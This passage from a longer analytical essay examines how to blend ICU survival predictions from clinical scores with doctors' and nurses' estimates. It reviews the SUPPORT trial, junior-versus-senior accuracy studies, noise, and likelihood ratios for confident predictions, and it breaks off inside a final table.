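The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two predictions, which is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The best weight on the human is therefore positive whenever the numerator is, and dividing the numerator by s_m s_h turns that condition into

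*r* < s_m ÷ s_h

A human who predicts worse than the model has a larger s_h, so the right-hand side is below 1, but the condition can still hold easily. Suppose the model's errors have a spread of 1, the doctor's have a spread of 1.5, and their correlation, *r*, is 0.3. The doctor adds information because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.67. The best weight for the doctor's estimate is 0.55 ÷ 2.35, or about 0.23.

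| Use of the doctor's prediction | Weight on doctor | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best blend | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Override every time | 1 | 2.25 |

If the model predicts a 50% risk and this doctor says 70%, the best blend is about 55%. Giving the doctor's estimate any weight up to 0.47 is more accurate than using the model alone. An equal split is slightly less accurate than the model alone, and always replacing the model's prediction with the doctor's more than doubles the error variance. The best blend lowers the variance by 13%, which reduces the typical error by only 7%.

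A doctor who is less accurate than the model can still help improve its predictions. For patients whose risk the model overestimates by 10 percentage points, the doctor's predictions are, with these numbers, only 4.5 points too high on average (0.3 × 1.5 × 10). The doctor does worse overall because the individual predictions are scattered widely around that average. But on average they are lower than the model's prediction and closer to the truth, so moving the model's prediction slightly toward the doctor's usually makes it more accurate.

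The best weight depends on both the doctor's skill and the overlap in errors. With the model's spread fixed at 1, it comes to:

| Spread of doctor's errors | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.08 |

A full override, with a weight of 1, is best only in a narrow range of cases. The doctor has to be the better predictor, and the doctor's errors have to correlate so strongly with the model's that the model adds nothing. By the same algebra, that happens when *r* reaches s_h ÷ s_m, which is 0.5 for a doctor whose errors are half as large as the model's. Meehl's broken leg case justifies a nearly full override for a different reason. A doctor who knows a decisive fact has almost no error in that case and should get almost all the weight, even if *r* is 0.

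The negative weight in the bottom corner applies to a doctor who errs in the same direction as the model, but by more. The formula then moves the prediction away from the doctor's estimate.

### Where the formula's assumptions fail

The formula assumes that neither predictor is biased, so each one's overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many patients. Doctors do not always meet this condition. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995) compared survival estimates by doctors, patients, and the relatives or others who make decisions for patients. The doctors did best overall, but their estimates were too pessimistic.

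Zhong and Lynn, in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, found little sign of this among 1,757 SUPPORT patients with advanced cancer. The average estimates of the patients' 484 doctors nearly matched actual survival at two and six months. Within single diagnoses, the doctors' averages were up to 9% off, compared with 3% for the model, so biases within groups of patients can cancel out in the overall average.

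Bias is fairly easy to correct. In the worked example, the blend would lose about two-fifths of its gain if the doctor were too pessimistic by as much as the model's typical error. Claeskens and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the formula corrects a steady bias. A regression does this automatically, but a plain average of two percentages does not.

Zhong and Lynn's analysis also bears on *r*. For every diagnosis, the doctors' average estimate and the model's were either both too high or both too low. Averages over whole diagnoses do not show how strongly errors correlate from patient to patient, but they are a reason not to assume that *r* is near 0. Blending cannot remove shared errors of this kind.

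Zhong and Lynn then plotted each doctor's difference from the model and labeled the differences optimistic or pessimistic "errors". That label is misleading, because if the differences were only errors, adding them could not have raised the AUC to 0.82.

A harder problem is that the formula treats the two spreads and the correlation as known. Nobody can observe a patient's true risk, only whether the patient died, so a hospital has to estimate the weight from past patients. Claeskens and colleagues show that uncertainty in the weight usually increases the blend's error. If the weight is estimated from separate data, this adds the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two predictions. In the worked example, the blend loses its advantage over the model once the standard error of the weight reaches 0.23, which is equal to the weight itself.

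Suppose the spreads in the example are 10 percentage points for the model and 15 for the doctor. A hospital would need roughly 150 to 200 moderate-risk patients to get the standard error down to 0.23. A study the size of the Porto comparison, with 72 patients, could easily produce a blend that does worse than the model. With 4,028 patients, the standard error would be about 0.05, small enough to keep nearly all the gain.

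In a related finding that economists call the forecast combination puzzle, a simple average often beats theoretically optimal weights because it has no estimation error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a correction that makes poorly performing optimal weights competitive again. If the doctors and the model are about equally accurate, as they seem to have been in SUPPORT, the best weight is one half however correlated their errors are. In that case, an equal split is a sensible starting point for a hospital with few past patients. It is a poor choice if one is much less accurate than the other.

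The formula is also limited because an average with both weights between 0 and 1 always lies between the two predictions, and the right answer is sometimes outside that range. Suppose half of all patients survive, and the doctor and the model each give one patient an 80% chance of survival, based on entirely separate evidence. Each set of evidence raises the odds of survival from 1:1 to 4:1, so together they raise the odds to 16:1, or a 94% chance. If both predictions relied on the same evidence, 80% would be right. Fitting a regression on log-odds to past patients can show where between 80% and 94% the combined prediction should fall. This may be relevant to SUPPORT, where combining the estimates also made it easier to identify patients who were very likely to live or very likely to die.

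Hospitals can also improve the inputs to a blend, for instance by averaging several doctors' estimates to reduce s_h or by adding nurses' predictions, as a later study in Philadelphia did.

### The SUPPORT trial

The SUPPORT researchers wanted better predictions to change how seriously ill people were treated. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports the results, including serious problems found in the observation phase. When patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), only 47% of their doctors knew it. Nearly half of do-not-resuscitate orders were written within two days of death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in an ICU.

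The researchers enrolled 4,804 patients and randomized them by their doctors' specialty group, with 2,652 in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group. Doctors in the intervention group received the model's estimate of the patient's chance of surviving to each day up to six months, along with estimates of the outcome of CPR and of disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to find out what the patient wanted, explain the likely outcomes and help plan care.

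None of the five targeted outcomes clearly changed. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups:

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 | 0.90–1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want CPR | 1.22 | 0.99–1.49 |
| Days in an ICU, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87–1.07 |
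| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00–1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99–1.12 |

The trial was large enough to show that the intervention probably did not reduce days spent in an ICU, on a ventilator or in a coma by more than 13%, though it may have somewhat improved doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed their CPR preferences, compared with 37% in the control group. The project cost $29 million, according to GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 years later* (2010).

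These results are not evidence against the model's accuracy or against blending. All five outcomes concerned care, not whether the doctors' predictions improved. The doctors received the model's estimates rather than the blend, and then decided alone. They already ranked patients as well as the model did, so they may often have learned little from its estimates.

A prediction can change a doctor's estimate without changing the treatment. For example, a doctor who suggests comfort care only when the chance of surviving six months is below 20% would not suggest it after correcting an estimate from 45% to 35%. Patients seem to have thresholds too. Zhong and Lynn report that SUPPORT's cancer patients overestimated their survival, but that those who thought they had at least a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care.

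Critics proposed many reasons for the failure. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) sorted them into 11 groups in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*. Some critics thought staff ignored the nurses, the intervention was too polite, or it presented the information badly. Others thought it started too late, measured the wrong outcomes, or tried to fix care that was not seriously flawed. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the groups and judged each explanation inadequate. Several of these researchers had worked on SUPPORT, so they were hardly neutral judges of its design.

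Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, found that the care team received the day-3 prognosis on time in 83% of cases, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the predictions never arrived. They concluded that the intervention was carried out "vigorously and completely", which seems generous for its other parts. In the first week, patients' own accounts of their preferences were unavailable in 56% of cases. The nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with each patient but only 3.5 with the patient's doctors, who received the predictions.

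The eleventh explanation was that SUPPORT had been wrong to try to improve care through individual decisions. Zhong and Lynn lean toward this view. They call the project's efforts to inform patients, families and doctors "utterly ineffectual", and note that where patients died depended strikingly on how many hospital beds were available. If habit and the supply of beds largely determine what happens, a more accurate prediction can do little to change it.

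Later trials fit this account fairly well. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* tested alerts for 14 clinical teams in three Australian hospitals. The alerts identified older patients who might be near the end of life and at risk of treatment that would not benefit them. Among 4,268 such patients, ICU admissions did not fall.

*Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating prediction from decision. The trial covered 3,500 hospital stays by seriously ill patients on ventilators in 17 American ICUs. In one group, the electronic record prompted clinicians to write down the patient's likely functioning in six months. In another, it prompted them to record whether they had offered treatment focused on comfort and, if not, why not. A third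 group received both prompts.

None of the prompts shortened hospital stays or changed mortality. But in the group where clinicians were asked only about comfort care, 10.9% of patients went on to a hospice, compared with 7.3% under usual care, and orders for comfort care came about a day earlier. The prompt for a prognosis alone did not have these effects. The trial had 22 secondary outcomes, so one or two positive results could be due to chance. The clinicians also wrote their own prognoses instead of receiving an algorithm's. Even so, asking clinicians about comfort care seems to have had more effect than asking them for a prognosis.

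## Junior and senior doctors judging the same patients

The value of an override or a blend depends on which doctor's estimate is used. An ICU's doctors range from interns in their first year after medical school to attendings with decades of practice, and at night the most senior doctor on the unit may be a trainee. A hospital must decide whether all doctors or only attendings may override a prediction. The most direct evidence comes from asking doctors of different ranks about the same patients and keeping their answers separate.

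Roy Poses, Robert Winkler and their colleagues compared junior and senior doctors' judgments of the same patients in a series of papers from around 1990. In *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?* (1990), they followed 269 consecutive ICU admissions. Within 24 hours of each admission, the patient's intern or resident, the ICU fellow and the attending on duty independently estimated the chance that the patient would leave the hospital alive. Inexperienced doctors sometimes have to judge very ill patients without supervision, so the researchers wanted to know whether averaging two juniors' estimates would work as well as asking an attending.

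| Estimate | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intern or resident | 0.126 | 0.83 |
| Fellow | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| Attending | 0.119 | 0.86 |
| Average of the two juniors | 0.117 | 0.85 |

The attendings' percentages were significantly better calibrated than those of either junior group and had significantly better Brier scores. All three groups ranked patients well, and their AUCs differed by no more than the standard error of each figure (0.03). The average of the two junior estimates ranked patients about as well as the attending did, and its percentages were slightly but significantly better than the attending's.

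Arithmetic guarantees part of this gain. For any two predictions *a* and *b* about the same patient,

squared gap of the average = mean of the two squared gaps − (*a* − *b*)² ÷ 4

Suppose the resident gives a patient a 60% chance of survival, the fellow says 90%, and the patient lives. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085. The average prediction, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. This is lower by 0.0225, a quarter of the squared difference between the two predictions (0.3²). If the patient dies, all the errors are much larger, but the reduction is the same. The Brier score of the average prediction is therefore never worse than the mean of the two doctors' scores, and it improves on that mean more when they disagree more. The average may still score worse than the better of the two doctors, or worse than an attending.

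The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate how far the juniors disagreed. Their Brier scores have a mean of 0.1265, while the average of their predictions scored 0.117. The difference of 0.0095 is a quarter of the mean squared disagreement, so a typical disagreement was about 20 percentage points, and a family could easily have heard two quite different prognoses on the same day. When two doctors are 20 points apart, at least one must be at least 10 points from the patient's true risk.

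In a logistic regression, the residents' and fellows' estimates each added information that the other lacked, so their disagreements were not just random. This may be because the resident had spent more time with the patient, while the fellow had seen more patients with similar illnesses.

### More reviewers or better reviewers

In *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, Winkler and Poses (1993) compared four types of doctor and averaged their survival estimates in combinations of two, three and four. The doctors with the most experience and expertise did best overall. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated and differed mainly in discrimination.

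This differs in emphasis from the 1990 paper, where the juniors' weakness was in calibration. Both can be true, since juniors can be measurably worse calibrated than the attendings and still be reasonably close. The distinction affects what a hospital can do, because refitting to past cases can correct a doctor's percentages, as it did for SAPS II in France, but not the order in which the doctor ranks patients.

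On average, performance improved on every measure as Winkler and Poses combined more doctors' estimates. But the best combination used only two doctors, one from each of the two types that did best individually.

To see why, suppose that *n* doctors are equally accurate and unbiased, that each has a typical error of *s*, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Then

typical error of the average = *s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*)

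If doctors' errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), averaging four doctors' predictions halves the typical error. But doctors who read the same chart and trained in the same hospital probably share many errors. If *r* is 0.6, averaging four predictions reduces the typical error by only 16%, and averaging two already reduces it by 11%.

Now suppose two of the four judges have typical errors a fifth larger than the other two. With *r* still at 0.6, the average of all four has a typical error of 0.92, against 1 for the best individual and 0.89 for the best pair. On average, the four together still beat a randomly chosen pair. This matches what Winkler and Poses found, so a unit that already has estimates from its two best judges may gain nothing by polling everyone else.

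### Later studies of seniority

Most later studies found no advantage for senior doctors. The closest repeat of the original design is *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* (Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues, 2022). At a university hospital in São Paulo, a resident, a fellow and a senior ICU doctor each estimated the chances of the same 118 patients, without seeing the others' answers. Most of the residents had graduated less than two years earlier, while the seniors had a median of 12 years since graduation. The AUC was 0.82 for residents, 0.80 for fellows and 0.81 for seniors, and all three groups were well calibrated. The relatives and others who made decisions for the patients reached only 0.63, so medical training did help.

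These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. The confidence intervals for the doctors' AUCs are about 0.15 wide, but the attendings' lead over the residents in the 1990 paper was only 0.03. Even with 269 patients, the AUCs alone could not have established that lead. The São Paulo patients had also been in the unit for up to 48 hours, so some residents may already have heard a senior colleague's opinion.

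Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues, in the *41st International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2022), studied 162 surgical patients in Ghent. Predictions of death in the hospital had an AUC of 0.85 for staff with more than 20 years' experience and 0.89 for staff with less than five years, but the difference was not significant. The experience groups seem to have mixed doctors with nurses, which makes the effect of a doctor's seniority harder to isolate.

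Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*, asked 18 doctors and 15 nurses in Shanghai to predict whether each patient would be alive on day 28.

| Years in the ICU | Doctors' answers correct | Nurses' answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 | 90.3% | 92.7% |
| 5–10 | 90.1% | 61.6% |
| Under 5 | 89.9% | 52.7% |

Only 15.1% of the 312 patients died, so always predicting survival would have been right 84.9% of the time, which makes the doctors' accuracy less impressive than it sounds. Two-thirds of the patients came to the unit after surgery, much of it planned. With so many easy cases, senior doctors had little room to outperform junior ones. Among patients with an APACHE II score above 14, the most senior doctors were right 78.5% of the time and the most junior 76.2%. The margin of error on that difference is at least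 6.6 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real five-point advantage for senior doctors.

There are reasons to doubt the nurses' dramatic results. Nurses with under five years' experience did hardly better than a coin toss. To be wrong that often, they must have wrongly predicted death in about a third of their answers, even if they missed every death. Only 15 of the unit's 60 nurses took part, and three of them had more than ten years' experience. Most of the other 45 declined because they doubted they could predict outcomes. On average, each nurse answered for 128 of the 312 patients. Huang and colleagues mention that senior nurses often look after less severely ill patients, so the three veterans may have had easier predictions to make.

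A much larger Brazilian study found no effect of expertise either. Ramos, Dias and Forte, in the *38th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2018), recorded doctors' prognoses for 2,374 patients at the moment of referral to intensive care. The doctors chose among survival without severe disability, survival with severe disability, and death. The AUC was only 0.61. Doctors gave about four in five patients the most optimistic prognosis, and a third of those patients died. On such a coarse scale, a senior doctor who thought a patient was almost certain to live and a junior who thought survival only a little more likely than not could give the same answer. If the patient died, their answers would count as equally wrong, whereas a Brier score based on their probability estimates would penalize the senior doctor more.

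Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021), in *The simple observational critical care studies*, included even less experienced judges: students, some of whom had completed only one year of their course. In Groningen, a medical or nursing student, a nurse and a doctor each predicted whether the patient would survive the hospital stay, within three hours of an emergency admission to the ICU. The AUC was 0.61 for students, 0.62 for nurses and 0.68 for doctors.

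The three groups did not differ significantly in the share of answers they got right. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* (2025), a short paper in *Critical Care*, cites this as evidence that experienced doctors predict no better than students. That slightly overstates the result, because the doctors had higher AUCs than the students, though they answered for fewer of the patients. Three hours after admission, an experienced doctor also has little response to treatment to interpret.

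The Groningen data also provide a simple test of voting. Each additional vote that a patient would die multiplied the odds of death by 2.4, and the number of votes had an AUC of 0.70, only 0.02 higher than the doctors alone. Some of this increase may reflect a finer scale, because a count from 0 to 3 can separate patients into four groups and a yes/no answer into two.

Experience may also teach doctors less about prognosis than we might expect. *Human judgment error* points out that people develop reliable intuition only when the signs they rely on have a stable relation to the outcome and they get clear, prompt feedback. ICU doctors may lack both. An attending who predicts a patient's outcome on Monday may be off duty when the patient leaves the unit, and may never compare the prediction with what happened. An excellent clinician with thirty years of experience could therefore give probability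 estimates that are hardly better than a fellow's.

The evidence suggests that senior doctors have a small advantage, which is easiest to detect when doctors of different seniority give percentages for the same patients. In the small Porto study, consultants also ranked patients better than residents did. None of the later studies is precise enough to rule out an advantage as small as the one in the 1990 paper.

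### Noise between doctors and within them

When doctors judge identical information differently, at least some of them must be wrong. *Human judgment error* calls this unwanted variation noise, to distinguish it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. According to the review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, medical researchers more often discuss noise as inter-rater or intra-rater reliability. Researchers can measure noise by comparing two or more judgments of the same case, without knowing which patients died.

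In a pilot study for the 2025 paper, 20 ICU clinicians estimated the risk of death for the same set of patient cases. The paper divides the variation in their answers into several parts, which an invented example with two doctors can illustrate:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor X | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Doctor Y | 40% | 50% | 90% | 60% |

System noise is the total disagreement about the same patients, here 20, 0 and 10 points. Part of it is level noise, the difference between the doctors' averages. Doctor Y is 10 points more pessimistic on average. The rest is pattern noise, which is how far the disagreement about each patient departs from that average difference. The disagreement is 10 points larger than average for patient 1 and 10 points smaller for patient 2. The mean squared disagreement is 167, of which level noise contributes 100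 and pattern noise 67.

Pattern noise can be stable or occasional. Doctor Y may always worry more than colleagues about patients with liver disease (stable pattern noise), or may have been tired when judging patient 1 (occasion noise). To separate the two, a researcher can show Y the same case again without warning. If Y now says 30%, some of the original 40% came from the occasion.

The pilot showed one case twice, third and then again as number 51. The clinicians did not know it was a repeat, and some gave it a different risk the second time. The paper reports the spread of answers to each case as system noise and the differences between clinicians' averages as level noise. It describes stable pattern noise but gives no figure, because that takes a further calculation across clinicians and cases. A single repeated case can show that occasion noise exists but gives only a rough idea of its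 size.

Disagreement between doctors is harder to interpret at the bedside than in the pilot. Everyone in the pilot had the same facts, so their differences were noise by definition. A resident and a fellow caring for a real patient may know different things, and in the 1990 paper each one's estimate added information to the other's. A hospital that trained all its doctors to give the same answer would reduce noise but could also lose that information.

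Doctors who reassess a real patient seem much more consistent than a repeated written case would suggest. *What Difference Do Two Days Make?* (Poses, Bekes and colleagues, 1990) compared doctors' estimates of prognosis with their second estimates 48 hours later. Expert committees had recommended using changes in prognosis to help decide when patients should leave intensive care, which only works if doctors revise their estimates. The doctors hardly revised theirs, and for interns and residents the first and second estimates had a correlation of 0.84.

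Doctors who were not stubborn could also have produced that correlation. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's estimates are correlated, because the second estimate adds new information to what the first already reflects. The correlation for such a forecaster equals the spread of the first set of estimates divided by the spread of the second. A value of 0.84 would fit a doctor whose estimates became 19% more spread out over the two days as some patients improved and others got worse. The interns and residents also provided only 181 pairs of estimates for the 269 patients. The missing pairs probably include some patients whose prognosis changed most because they died or recovered quickly.

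Memory is another likely reason for the consistency. A doctor can remember Monday's estimate on Wednesday and stay close to it, whereas the clinicians in the pilot did not know they had seen case 51 before. Whatever the reason, asking the same doctor again is a weak check on an earlier override. Averaging the two answers also helps little, because they are so similar. A hospital that wants a fresh opinion on the third day should ask someone else.

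### Who should be allowed to override

An algorithm gives the same prediction for the same inputs. If doctors can override it, the final prediction depends partly on which doctor is on duty. Overrides therefore improve predictions only if doctors use enough unrecorded information to make up for the noise they add.

Limiting overrides to attendings would help a little. In the 1990 paper, an attending's Brier score was 0.0075 lower than the mean of the two juniors' scores. Averaging the juniors' estimates gave a score 0.0095 below that mean, so a second opinion improved the score slightly more than seniority did. A hospital would probably do better to require two independent estimates than one from a senior doctor. When an attending is available, Winkler and Poses's results suggest pairing that attending with the next best judge instead of letting either decide alone.

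For the patient discussed earlier, SAPS II predicted a risk of 84%, 16 points above the true risk of 68%. If the resident says 45% and the fellow 85%, replacing the score with either estimate would make the prediction worse, since they are off by 23 and 17 points. Their average, 65%, is off by only 3 points. But if the fellow had also been far too low, at 49%, the average would have been 47%, and overriding the score with it would have increased the error to 21 points.

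The formula for averages shows when two juniors can stand in for a senior. If all three are unbiased and the juniors are equally accurate, the juniors' average is better when

*r* < 2 × (senior's typical error ÷ junior's typical error)² − 1

where *r* is the correlation between the juniors' errors. If their typical error is a tenth larger than the senior's, they can replace the senior as long as *r* is below 0.65. If it is a fifth larger, *r* has to be below 0.39. If it is 40% larger, their errors have to be almost unrelated. Two first-year interns who have just discussed the patient are unlikely to meet that condition, while a resident and a fellow who examined the patient separately might.

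The two juniors should therefore write down their percentages before they talk to each other. The 1990 paper compares this to a secret ballot. *Human judgment error* recommends software that collects and combines independent estimates, but accepts that doctors who work together cannot always judge independently. The hospital should also check the juniors' past predictions for a shared bias, such as pessimism, because averaging their estimates would not remove it.

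Rank is also a poor guide to who knows the patient. *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* (2018) compared predictions by ICU doctors and internists, who treat adult illnesses on general wards, for 201 patients being considered for intensive care. In predicting survival with intensive care, the internists had an AUC of 0.76 and the ICU doctors 0.63. The internists may have done better because they had known the patients longer, but this is one study, and the ICU doctors' estimates were also closely tied to who got a bed. A hospital that let only ICU specialists override the algorithm could exclude the doctor who knows the most about the patient beyond what is in the records.

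An attending who can point to a decisive fact that the juniors missed, such as a rare complication they have never seen, should still be able to overrule their average estimate. If the attending has only a general feeling that the patient will do badly, the hospital should average the attending's estimate with the juniors'.

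## Philadelphia: predictions on which doctors and nurses were confident and agreed

A doctor who can't point to a decisive fact may still be right, and a hospital needs some way to tell when. It can easily ask how sure the doctor feels and whether the patient's nurse independently expects the same outcome. A study in the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals in Philadelphia tested both as signs that the doctor is right.

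Between October 2013 and May 2014, the researchers enrolled 303 patients in five ICUs. All had spent three to six days in the unit and had needed a ventilator for more than two days, drugs to support their circulation for more than one day, or both. The researchers left out patients with shorter stays partly because their outcomes are often obvious, so the study had fewer of the easy cases that made the Shanghai doctors look accurate.

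Each patient's attending doctor and bedside nurse made six yes-or-no predictions. The first was whether the patient would leave the hospital alive. The others were about six months later: whether the patient would be alive, back in their original home, able to use the toilet alone, able to climb ten stairs, and able to think clearly. The doctors and nurses rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 ("not confident at all") to 5 ("very confident"), and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as confident. 47 doctors and 128 nurses took part, and 65% of the nurses' predictions came on their first day with the patient. The researchers learned the six-month outcomes of 299 patients, 130 of whom had died.

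### What confidence added

Doctors predicted six-month death with an AUC of 0.76, significantly better than the nurses' 0.69. On the other five outcomes the two groups did about equally well. Splitting the predictions by confidence made a much larger difference:

| AUC for each outcome | Doctors, confident | Doctors, not confident | Nurses, confident | Nurses, not confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
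| Death in the hospital | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Death within six months | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Not back in original home | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Unable to use the toilet alone | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Unable to climb ten stairs | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Impaired thinking | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

For six-month death, a doctor's prediction that the patient would die had a likelihood ratio of 5.91 overall and 33.00 when the doctor was confident. Few diagnostic tests in medicine do as well as 33, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.34 to 130.63. The published ratios and totals imply these counts for the 120 confident predictions:

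| | Died within six months | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor predicted death** | 33 | 2 |
| **Doctor predicted survival** | 7 | 78 |

The doctors confidently predicted death for 33 of the 40 patients who died and 2 of the 80 who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of 33 (33/40 divided by 2/80). The ratio would have been 22 if they had wrongly predicted death for one more survivor, and 66 with one fewer. They were right about 111 of these 120 patients, or 92.5%. By subtraction, they were right about roughly 68% of the patients they were unsure of, and an unsure prediction of death had a likelihood ratio of about 3.

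### Where confidence did not help

Confidence was a poor guide to whether patients would die in the hospital. Doctors were confident about 158 patients, of whom 19 died. The same kind of reconstruction shows that they predicted death for 16 of these patients and were right about eight. Overall, they were right about 139 of the 158, the same number as if they had predicted survival for everyone.

Doctors' predictions of hospital death were right more often when the doctors were unsure (21 of 33) than when they were confident. The patients they were unsure about were much sicker, and 36% of them died, compared with 12% of the patients they were confident about. Confident predictions still had a higher likelihood ratio (7.3 against about 3.2), but those patients' lower starting risk outweighed this.

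Doctors predicted deaths within six months better than deaths during the current hospital stay. They may be able to recognize patients who won't recover without knowing whether they will die before or after discharge. Nearly half of the Philadelphia deaths came after discharge. Another study polled ICU staff daily about 350 patients with stays of more than three days. At least one person predicted hospital death for 187 patients, and only 56% of them died in the hospital. But of the 120 patients for whom more than one person made that prediction, 93% were dead within six months.

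Predictions about thinking were the other exception. Confident doctors missed 22 of the 32 survivors who later reported impaired thinking. The Philadelphia researchers point out that even formal cognitive tests at discharge fail to predict this outcome, and confidence cannot help much if nothing at the bedside yet indicates it.

### From a 40% risk to 96%

Suppose a score gives a patient a 40% risk of dying within six months, and a confident doctor predicts death. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 33 gives odds of 22 to 1, or a risk of about 96%. The result depends heavily on which ratio is used:

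| Doctor's prediction | Likelihood ratio | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death, confident | 33.00 | 96% |
| Death, confident (lower confidence limit) | 8.34 | 85% |
| Death, any level of confidence | 5.91 | 80% |
| Death, unsure | about 3 | 67% |
| Survival, confident | 0.18 | 11% |

If wrongly predicting death is four times as bad as wrongly predicting survival, changing a prediction to "will die" is justified only when the risk of death is above 80%. With a likelihood ratio of 33, a confident doctor could justify that change for any patient whose score gave a risk above 11%. With a likelihood ratio of 8.34, the score would have to give a risk of at least 32%.

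The ratio must also be for the same outcome that the algorithm predicts. SAPS II and APACHE II predict death in the hospital, and the ratio for confident predictions of that outcome was 7.32, which raises a 40% risk to 83%. A reviewer who applied the ratio of 33 to a SAPS II risk would be revising it with evidence about a different outcome.

The calculation also assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same at every level of the score. For example, a doctor who relies only on the score might predict death for 100 patients with a 60% risk and survival for 100 patients with a 20% risk. The high-risk group would include 60 of the 80 patients who die and 40 of the 120 who survive, so the likelihood ratio for the doctor's predictions of death would be 2.25. Multiplying the odds of death for a patient with a 60% risk by 2.25 raises the estimated risk to 77%, but the true risk is still 60% because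 the doctor's prediction adds no information to the score.

Statisticians have criticized this assumption since the 1970s, as *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) recounts. For example, *Limitations of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio, and bayes' theorem* (1997) found that an exercise test detected a substantially larger share of heart disease cases in some groups of patients than in others. ICU doctors' predictions are not independent of the scores either. *Factors associated with physicians' predictions of six-month mortality in critically ill patients* (2020) linked the Philadelphia doctors' predictions to age, cancer and the APACHE III score. Multiplying a score's odds by the doctor's full ratio therefore probably counts some facts twice.

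The Philadelphia researchers checked part of the assumption. They divided patients into four groups by APACHE III score and found generally similar likelihood ratios for six-month survival in each. This gives some support for using the overall ratio of 5.91 at different levels of severity. It gives little support for using the ratio of 33 that way, because the check covered all predictions, and splitting 35 confident predictions of death four ways would leave about nine in each group.

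The doctors and nurses knew things that the scores left out. Adding their predictions and confidence ratings to a model built from clinical variables, including APACHE III, significantly raised the AUC for hospital death, six-month death and return home. This needs confirming in new patients, since extra inputs nearly always improve a model's fit to the patients used to build it. But it agrees with what the staff said they had considered, which included factors missing from a first-day score. In *Contributors to intensive care unit clinicians’ predictions of patient outcomes* (2018), they often mentioned the patient's trajectory, and nurses who expected survival commonly cited behavior and social support.

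A hospital with enough past cases could estimate how much a confident prediction adds once the score is known:

log-odds of death = *a* + *b* × (log-odds from the score) + *c* × (1 if a confident doctor predicts death, otherwise 0)

The multiplier for the odds is then *e* raised to the power *c*. If doctors mostly repeat the score, *c* will be near 0 and the multiplier near 1.

### When doctor and nurse agree

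A second opinion might catch some errors in confident predictions. In Philadelphia, a patient's doctor and nurse were both confident and made the same prediction in 22% to 33% of cases, depending on the outcome. For six-month death, the likelihood ratio of a shared, confident prediction of death was 40.35.

That looks better than the doctors' 33.00, but it comes from 66 patients, with 14 correct predictions of death and one wrong one, and the confidence interval runs from 5.73 to 284.28. Doctors had confidently predicted death for 35 patients. In the other 20 cases the nurse either disagreed or was unsure, and the doctors were right in 19 of them. Requiring a confident nurse to agree would have excluded more than half of the doctors' confident predictions of death without making the rest any more accurate.

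Agreement may help more with outcomes that doctors find harder to predict. The ratio for not returning home was 5.62 for confident doctors and 15.24 when a confident nurse agreed. The ratio for hospital death rose from 7.32 to 17.33, but doctors and nurses both confidently predicted hospital death for only seven patients, three of whom survived.

The Chicago researchers gathered more opinions about each patient. In *Power and limitations of daily prognostications of death*, Meadow, Pohlman and colleagues (2011) followed 560 patients in one medical ICU. Every day they asked the attending, fellow, resident and nurse whether the patient would die in the hospital or survive to discharge. They collected more than 6,000 predictions but did not record how confident the doctors and nurses were.

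At least one person predicted death for 206 patients, and 52% of them died in the hospital. The figure was 66% for the 145 patients who had a day with more than one such prediction, and 84% for the 94 who had a unanimous day. PulmCCM's *It's official -- Someone's being too negative*, a summary of the study, gives 52% to 66% as the accuracy of disputed predictions. That is a misreading, because both of the larger groups include the patients with a unanimous day. Subtracting one group from the next, and using PulmCCM's total of 127 deaths, gives a clearer picture:

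| Greatest agreement on death on any day | Patients | Died in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody predicted death | 354 | 20 (6%) |
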